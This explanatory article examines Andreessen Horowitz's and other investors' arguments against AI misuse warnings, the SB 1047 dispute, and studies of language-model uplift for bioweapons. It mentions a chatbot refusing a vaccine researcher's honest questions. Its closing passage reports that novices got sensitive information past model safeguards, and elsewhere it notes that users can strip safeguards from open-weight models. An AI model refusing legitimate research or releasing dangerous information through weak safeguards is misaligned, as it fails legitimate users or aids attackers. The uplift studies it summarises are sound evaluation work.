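# Andreessen Horowitz and other tech-industry critics on AI, bioweapons and cyberattacks

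## Who are the industry critics, and why do they distrust warnings about AI misuse?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Since 2023, many researchers and officials, and some of the companies that build these models, have warned that they could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Some technology investors and founders dispute these warnings or oppose the laws proposed in response. The most prominent of them work at Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm usually known as a16z.

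Much of the dispute is about *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI model. Uplift is close to zero if a chatbot only repeats what an attacker could find in a library, but it may be large if the chatbot corrects the attacker's mistakes in the laboratory or writes a working hacking tool for someone who cannot program. Both sides pay most attention to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a new danger would probably appear there first. *Open-weight models* are harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards.

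### The firm and its stake

Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers, founded a16z with Ben Horowitz in 2009. Like other venture capital firms, it buys shares in young companies, most of which fail, and earns its money from the few that grow very large. TIME, citing The Information, reported that a16z backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Introducing an interview with Andreessen, the podcaster Harry Stebbings said the firm manages over $90 billion, according to a transcript on Versolexis.

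Laws that delay the release of models, or make developers liable for what users do with them, could reduce the value of these holdings, as could laws about more ordinary harms. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm. They include a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models and a company that sells AI for cheating in tests and job interviews.

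### The essay of June 2023

Andreessen set out his position in an essay of about 7,000 words that a16z published on its website in June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Technology analyst Ben Thompson, who interviewed him about the essay for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, wrote that he generally agreed with Andreessen's view.

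In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considered five fears about AI and rejected four. He argued that AI will not kill everyone because a program is not alive and has no wish to kill. He regarded the fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation as a pretext for censorship. The fear of mass unemployment, in his view, rests on the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He also argued that AI will not concentrate wealth because its makers earn the most by selling it cheaply to everybody.

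In 2023, Andreessen accepted the fifth fear, that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things." He named criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and added "no question". He granted that uplift exists, without estimating its size, but disagreed with the remedy.

He argued that a ban on AI could not work because AI, unlike plutonium, is "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". Thousands of free courses, books and papers teach people how to build it, and the number of open-source versions grows daily. He wrote that AI "is like air – it will be everywhere". In his view, a government could stop its spread only by monitoring every computer and seizing processors from their owners, which would destroy the free society it was trying to protect.

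Andreessen offered two remedies in place of a ban. The first was to enforce existing law. He noted that hacking into the Pentagon and robbing a bank are already crimes, and said the same of bioweapons: "Create a bioweapon? That's a crime." He knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was not already illegal, and said legislators could ban any new one that somebody identified. But prosecution comes after the harm, and Andreessen wanted the authorities to prevent crimes where they could, so his second remedy was to use AI for defence. He argued that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it powerful in the hands of people "whose job it is to prevent bad things from happening". He wanted major efforts in cyberdefence, biological defence and the pursuit of terrorists.

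The essay closes with a five-point plan. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but without government protection from competitors. Startups should compete freely, without government favours or obstacles. Open-source AI should face "no regulatory barriers". Governments and private firms should work together to use AI to strengthen society's defences. Finally, the West should develop AI faster than China. Andreessen called China's possible dominance in AI the greatest risk of all.

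The comparison with air fits some kinds of AI better than others. Anyone can study neural networks for free, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of money, so only a few companies have the most capable models at any moment. A government could regulate those companies without policing everyone's computer. Andreessen's point is stronger for open-weight models, which a government cannot withdraw after release. Controls on frontier models can therefore only delay the spread of their capabilities until open-weight developers catch up.

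He also left out measures between a ban and no new rules. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release or train it to refuse some requests, and laws can require either step. Neither stops AI from spreading to people with ordinary uses for it.

### Replies to the two remedies

Another investor, who works in private equity, objected early to Andreessen's first remedy, pointing out in *Why AI may not save the world* that laws against killing do not stop people from killing. This proves less than the writer supposed, because no law stops every crime and Andreessen did not promise that one would. The objection is stronger for harms so large that punishing someone afterwards is not an adequate response, and it came up again in 2024 in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

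The writer Alan Jacobs asked who would carry out the second remedy. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, he observed that biological defence is a job for states, while Andreessen seemed to want the state kept out of AI. This criticism is only partly fair, because the five-point plan includes a role for governments in defence, though not in regulating the technology.

Attack and defence may not gain equally from the same AI tool. *The pessimist* (2026), a blog entry, quotes a post by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that capable models could quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level weapons, whereas defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to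 test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions. Software defenders can sometimes send out a repair within hours. Using AI for defence may therefore work much better against cyberattacks than against pathogens, but Andreessen treated the two alike.

### Baptists, bootleggers and Little Tech

Andreessen divided people who warn about AI into two groups, using terms that the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 from the history of American alcohol prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe that society needs new restrictions to avert disaster. "Bootleggers" stand to profit from the restrictions, as liquor smugglers did when legal sales stopped. He argued that the bootleggers in AI are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competition. He also counted many paid safety researchers as bootleggers.

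Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. Reformers meant it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but by 2023 those banks had grown much larger. The example is weaker than it looks because the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, and Andreessen did not try to separate the law's effect from that trend.

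A year later, he and Horowitz turned the idea into a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They used "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to the large, established companies of Big Tech, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They wrote that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" through *regulatory capture*, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out.

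Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Established companies gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.
2. Fear of a catastrophe makes legislators willing to pass such rules.
3. The heads of the leading AI companies voice that fear and offer to help write the rules.
4. Therefore AI safety laws will mainly protect the leading companies from startups and open-source developers.

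Critics of the AI companies often also conclude that the warnings are inflated or false. That does not follow from the first three statements, because a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, as makers of fire doors do. Andreessen conceded this when he wrote that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

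### Does the argument hold?

The first premise holds when a rule costs every company about the same amount. The expense of a legal department is minor for a large company but may bankrupt a firm of ten people. Legislators can weaken this effect by exempting small developers, so how well the premise holds depends on the text of each law.

The critics' further claim that the warnings are a commercial device needs evidence about who gives them and since when. Alexander (2026) collected some in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,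 two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign on the danger, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also traces Amodei's worries to October 2013, when Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the risk from superintelligent AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said he hoped competing AI developers would cooperate on safety. A wish to protect Anthropic cannot explain these views, because he held them before the company existed.

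All this is good evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence about bioweapons and cyberattacks, because Alexander's essay is mainly about human extinction and an expert in machine learning has no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a virus. Sincere people can also support rules that happen to enrich them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that AI insiders believe their own warnings, but adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them".

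In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and regulation of the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued much the same, criticized President Trump for saying that AI needs no rules, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In this form, the capture argument still holds as a reason to watch who drafts the law, and people who think the danger is real have as much reason to make it as people who don't.

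If motives count against Anthropic, they count against a16z too. Jacobs wrote of Andreessen that the more AI succeeds, "the more *he* gets paid". Andreessen never examined his own interest while questioning everyone else's. Jacobs also followed a link that Andreessen gave as evidence of people paid to attack AI, and it led to a Stanford report that found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), thought the Little Tech label was hollow because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies.

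Financial interest is a poor guide to what investors say. Point Nine, a venture capital firm, also funds AI startups and has a stake much like a16z's. Yet its June 2023 reply to Andreessen, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, criticized him for attacking the characters of worried scientists while barely addressing their arguments.

Testing a claim about uplift is a better way to settle it than looking at who has a financial interest in it. Andreessen demanded of those who fear killer AI, "What is the testable hypothesis?" For misuse, the answer is fairly plain. Researchers can give one group of people an AI model and another group only a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results.

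### Others who argue this way

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, invests in Anthropic but criticises its politics. In September 2026 he warned that regulation driven by fear could produce an oligopoly, with a few firms holding power over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also praised Anthropic's performance and said he was proud to back it. His shares would presumably gain value if the rules entrenched Anthropic, so his warning goes against one of his own interests, though he also has other companies' interests to consider.

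Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups, opposed SB 1047 on behalf of small developers. Unlike a16z, it has put much of its political effort into antitrust action against the largest platforms. David Sacks, an investor who became an adviser to President Trump, brought the capture charge into government in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain favourable regulation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is calm because he holds that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence requires. Alexander mentions that LeCun, too, runs an AI company, worth $3 billion. Even if LeCun is right, a program far less intelligent than a human can still help a novice write malicious code.

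### What Andreessen says now, and what the firm spends

Andreessen's tone hardened after the first essay. In a later manifesto, he listed the "enemies" of technology and called impeding AI "a form of murder", as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reported.

Andreessen's public remarks in 2026 focus more on delay. In April he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast, given the messy reality of eight billion people, according to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive. In June he named regulation, policy choices and infrastructure shortages among the main barriers to progress, in a conversation that a16z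 published as *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). The point about delay is reasonable for hospitals and schools, which adopt new tools slowly, but it is little reason to worry less about misuse, since an attacker can start using a model without any institution's approval.

The firm has also spent heavily on politics. In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who oppose it, whatever their party or other views. Johnston wrote that by January 2026 a16z was spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy. It had helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and had successfully pressed for a presidential order against state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, named a16z and OpenAI as backers of super PACs that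 sought to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

The largest such network, Leading the Future, began work in August 2025. Supporters of stricter rules soon had their own network, Public First. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this in a single New York contest, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

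Both networks then grew cautious as public anger rose over data centres and jobs. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as did the networks' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and calculated that most of the money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

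## What did Andreessen Horowitz argue against California's SB 1047, and was it right?

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models, and a16z became one of its best-known opponents. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August. Several disputes about the bill therefore depend on when a complaint was made, since one that was fair in July could be out of date by September.

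### What the bill required

The bill applied to *covered models*, which legislators defined mainly as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Until June, it also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. In the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), legislators removed that performance test and limited the bill to models whose training computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

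The bill aimed to prevent *critical harm*, which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered similar harm from a model acting on its own, and any other comparably grave harm. Harm from publicly accessible information did not count. In August legislators narrowed this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model. Calvin (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill would still cover, for example, a model that combined obscure virology papers, as an expert might, into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

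Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours but did not need a licence. The committee called these requirements "not onerous" because the leading developers already claimed to follow similar procedures, but the law firm Orrick (2024) described "substantial compliance obligations".

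The disputes also involve *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on new data, and *derivatives*, which are copies of a covered model, with or without changes. The table compares the committee's June version with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had passed by 29 August.

| Provision | Committee version, 18 June | Final version, August |
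|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | The same |
| Fine-tuned models covered | At least 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning on a covered model | The same, if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement, with no perjury clause |
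| Shutdown | Covered models, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the development cost without labour, 30% for repeat violations | Up to 10% of the computing cost, 30% for repeats, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

### The exchange of summer 2024

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, set out the firm's case on 19 June 2024 in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. His main objection was that the bill regulated models instead of the people who misuse them. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", tougher action against malicious users and more investment in defensive AI. He called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction and theoretical", and the bill itself "blatant regulatory capture".

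Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the harms listed in the bill, and would be liable for any misuse, even of a version that somebody else had modified. He compared this to holding a carmaker liable for every accident in a car that the driver had altered. He predicted that founders would move away rather than risk jail or ruin.

Y Combinator organised its own letter that month. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

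Wiener (2024) answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so no one could go to prison for a mistaken forecast about a model. He said the bill did not cover startups, because none of its duties applied below $100 million. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer. He also complained that neither firm had proposed another way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

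Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Most of it concerns startups, perjury, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce. He did not deny that a model might help people make weapons, dispute any evidence about this, or cite any study of it.

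### Does it matter that the harms are already crimes?

Ramaswamy addressed misuse in one short passage. He wrote that federal law already punishes people who create weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, so a law that targeted AI "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would bring "little marginal benefit". Andreessen had made the same argument in his 2023 essay.

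But the federal statutes Ramaswamy cited mostly don't cover the careless developers SB 1047 would have regulated. The bioweapons statute, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly make or keep a biological weapon. A developer who carelessly releases a model that helps someone do so has not committed that crime.

Criminal law also prevents harm mainly by deterring people. Prison is a weak threat to a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, or to a hacker whose own government shelters him. Punishing an attacker afterwards cannot undo an epidemic, and few companies could pay damages for thousands of deaths. Governments therefore seldom rely on punishment alone for dangers of this size. The United States, for example, bans bioweapons and also requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register, screen their staff and secure their samples.

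Ramaswamy weakened his own point later in the letter. He argued that SB 1047 created new liability because software developers face only limited liability under existing tort law, the law under which injured people sue. If so, existing law gives developers less reason to be careful, and the bill was not redundant. But the case he cited concerns purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so it has little bearing on a bystander injured in an attack. Wiener had the opposite problem, because stressing that victims could already sue made the bill seem to add less. It mostly added a duty to test and take precautions before anyone was hurt.

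A better argument for a16z's position is that regulating general-purpose models can burden people who do nothing harmful. A law against bioweapons burdens almost nobody except people who want one, but a duty on a model's maker applies whatever its customers do. Those customers may face higher prices, later releases or a chatbot that refuses a vaccine researcher's honest questions. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Ramaswamy added that American technology companies have usually been free to research and publish as they like, and that regulation has begun only when a product reaches consumers.

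The strength of this objection depends on how many developers the law covers and how much danger it removes. SB 1047 exempted nearly all developers, and the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would carry out safety tests. Ramaswamy described the benefits to California as "essentially nil" without estimating the danger, so he assessed only the costs. Regulating use instead is also difficult for open-weight models, because no company can see what people do with copies on their own machines.

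### Three claims checked against the bill

Midha was wrong when he said that developers must prove that a model cannot be misused. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and defined the phrase as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Earlier versions had asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of them, which is closer to Midha's description but still doesn't require proof. He must have known about the June amendments, since he discussed the $100 million floor they introduced.

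He also asked whether that $100 million included researchers' salaries and data purchases. It did not, because only computing power counted. He asked whether earlier training runs counted too, and the bill's text was less clear on that.

His forecast that the threshold would soon catch small developers rested partly on the removed performance test. He reasoned that better algorithms would let smaller models match a 10^26 model. But after 5 June, a model that needed less computing power would have fallen outside the bill. Falling prices would have had the same effect, because a 10^26 model that cost less than $100 million would no longer have counted. The committee saw this as a possible gap that the legislature might later have to close.

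Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI startups "have training costs that routinely exceed" the bill's $100 million threshold. He cited a newspaper article about investment in AI startups and noted that several companies in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million. But the money a startup raises also pays for staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers, and may have to last for years, so it doesn't show the cost of training one model. The bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training, which no known model had passed by the time of the June hearing. A few very well-funded startups might have reached both thresholds later, but a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford to test the model.

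Ramaswamy said that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B already exceeded 3×10^25 operations, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably did too. He was counting all the computing power used to train them. The bill applied that figure only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three was made that way.

The letter's data on growth are more useful. Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the largest models would soon have passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill was meant to cover those models, and the estimate doesn't show that "a large number of startups" would have passed the threshold too. He compared the threshold to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would now apply to a smartphone. The bill's minimum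 training cost made the threshold less likely to become outdated in this way for newly trained models, though fine-tuned models had no such minimum until August.

Ramaswamy also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Both the June and the final texts defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold, so a startup that made small changes to somebody else's model would not have had a developer's duties.

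### Where a16z had a point

The perjury clause was a real weakness in the bill. Y Combinator's claim about jail was false, as the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception*, an attack on the whole campaign. Ramaswamy criticized the clause more carefully. He accepted that perjury must be wilful, but pointed out that company officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that might never happen. He argued that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. He exaggerated when he suggested that leaving out a remote danger could make an officer a criminal, since an honest judgment is not a lie. Even so, the clause frightened founders and did little for safety, and Wiener removed it in August.

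Ramaswamy was also right that "reasonable assurance" was vague, because the bill said only what the term did not mean. The amended bill instead used "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases, and listed factors for judging it. He also worried that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, and the final bill exempted those documents from disclosure.

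Ramaswamy read the shutdown rule more closely than Wiener did. Wiener said it applied only to models within the developer's control, but Ramaswamy noted that the June version applied that limit to derivatives and not to "a covered model" itself. Legislators added the missing words in August. The omission mattered less than it seemed to, because the bill already classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model would not have come with a built-in kill switch.

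Wiener made a larger mistake about penalties. In July he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But the June text allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Calvin listed the restriction of penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk among the August changes, and even the amended bill did not require a catastrophe. Wiener also said that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, but its definition of a developer did not include that condition.

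The committee shared some of the critics' doubts about open-weight models, which were the hardest problem. Under its version of the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for a covered model. Yet much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI said that fine-tuning starts to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

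A company that publishes its model's weights can't watch for dangerous fine-tuning and stop it, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, so the same duty would have been much harder for it to meet. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and made the original developer answerable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". These changes protected startups that build on open models, but a company such as Meta would still have had to consider what strangers might do with its largest releases. Midha's comparison with carmakers overstated the bill's reach, but he identified a duty that might have kept companies from publishing some open-weight models.

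### The veto and the laws that followed

Other opponents joined in August. NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, warned on 6 August of "severe unintended consequences". The next day Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener her own objections. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of her claims were factually inaccurate. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill, but still objected to its focus on speculative misuse. That objection concerned the size of the danger, which Ramaswamy had not addressed.

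The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of the risk of their use, so it would have missed small models in dangerous settings and imposed strict rules on large models in harmless ones. His objection resembles Midha's call to regulate applications, but it does not support leaving developers unregulated, and Newsom did not adopt the claim that existing criminal law was enough.

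Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and its work preceded a new bill by Wiener, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores. Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal action to override such state laws.

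## Do language models add to the risk of bioweapons?

Jaikumar Ramaswamy's letter against SB 1047 did not estimate how much a model could help someone make a weapon. His colleague Martin Casado, who leads a16z's investments in AI infrastructure, came closer to addressing this question in December 2024, after the bill's defeat. *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that lawmakers should regulate AI only where it creates *marginal risk*. The phrase usually means the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and other tools.

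Casado writes that decades of policy already govern computer systems, including AI. He thinks lawmakers should depart from that policy only once they understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems. He writes that they don't yet understand this, because the discussion still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals". He adds that earlier alarms came to little. Many people called GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People also feared that deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings) would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado had not seen one meaningful example. He suggests that the best policy may be to invest aggressively in AI.

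His starting point suits software better than pathogens. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological virus isn't attacking a computer, so it is more useful to compare the chatbot with a textbook, a search engine or a helpful biologist. Policy for computer systems offers little guidance on any of these.

The false alarms are a reason to be wary of new warnings, but neither concerned biology, and GPT-2 was far too weak to advise anyone in a laboratory. A few years without a serious biological attack are also little evidence about the risk, because such attacks are rare. If AI doubled the yearly chance of one from 2% to 4%, two years without an attack would still be 92% likely, compared with 96% if AI had changed nothing.

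### How much does Casado claim?

In the article, Casado claims only that nobody understands the marginal risk yet, which is weaker than saying there is none. He never mentions bioweapons. He writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", but his examples are self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, which aren't relevant to misuse.

He went further in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a podcast interview from when California was debating SB 1047. He contrasted real attacks on hospitals in the early days of the internet with "theoretical threats on bioweapons that don't even exist yet". He called the idea that AI differs fundamentally from earlier software "wildly baseless", and said that people wanted to protect themselves from "something that's not a threat".

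In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he said that nobody had shown "at all" that AI poses a risk that today's computer systems do not. He later called marginal risk "still an open research question". The two statements are compatible, but an open question doesn't support the claim that there is no threat.

In the 2024 interview, Casado also conceded that he would support rules for a single mechanism with massive destructive power, and that biology could supply one because organisms multiply exponentially. He then set the point aside because computers are not biological systems. But people who worry about bioweapons fear that AI will help somebody make a virus, which is biological and can multiply exponentially.

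Casado relies on Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for the view that marginal risk is an unsolved research problem. The two appeared together at a conference that Brice (2024) covered in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. Song complained of rushed bills and "a madness about AI regulation", but the policy proposal she had co-written also called for more transparency about how developers design their models and better monitoring after release. She responded to the uncertainty by asking developers for more information, whereas Casado mostly wants lawmakers to wait. At the same event, he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that academics and technologists should inform policymakers instead.

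### Two meanings of marginal risk

Casado credits leading academics with the idea of focusing on marginal risk, but he uses the phrase in a narrower sense than many of them do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper that Song co-wrote, asked how much open-weight models add to the risk from existing technology or from closed models. Their method has six steps:

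1. Name the threat, and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted, for example, that an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet. They stressed that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but did mean the studies could not show that open models had increased the risk.

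Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change of policy. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain biological attack, and a new model raises the number to 10,000. Kapoor and colleagues would find a large increase in marginal risk, unless existing or new defences could absorb it. Casado might find no marginal risk, because the pathogen, the crime and the law against it would be unchanged.

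The two definitions would give the same answer if Casado thought a tenfold increase was big enough to require a new kind of policy, but his own example suggests he does not. He told the 2024 interviewer that a caller imitating his voice had nearly persuaded his parents to hand over $10,000, and that the police said the caller was human. Casado said that even if AI could do the same, it would not be "a paradigmatic shift", but he did not consider how many more parents AI could call.

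Kapoor and colleagues treated a similar case differently. They found considerable marginal risk from open image models because the models made it much easier for non-experts to produce fake sexual images of others, even though people had used Photoshop to make such images for years.

In the January 2026 podcast, Ramaswamy used "marginal risk" in yet another sense, to mean whatever existing laws don't cover. By that definition, bioweapons add almost no marginal risk, no matter how many people learn to make them, because making one is already a crime.

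### What the experiments found

When Casado wrote his article, the published experiments mostly supported him. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024, one by the research institute RAND and the other by OpenAI. Both found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The studies tested planning and the search for information but not laboratory work, and they used much weaker models than those of 2025.

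The evidence changed in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving practical problems in virus experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model beat 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, identifies that model as OpenAI's o3.

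Anthropic ran its own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without its models. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. They also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants. Casado doesn't object to companies taking such steps voluntarily, only to regulators imposing them on everyone.

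Zhang and colleagues then ran a longer study themselves. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several frontier models. Another 47, who had technical training but little biology, typically each did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

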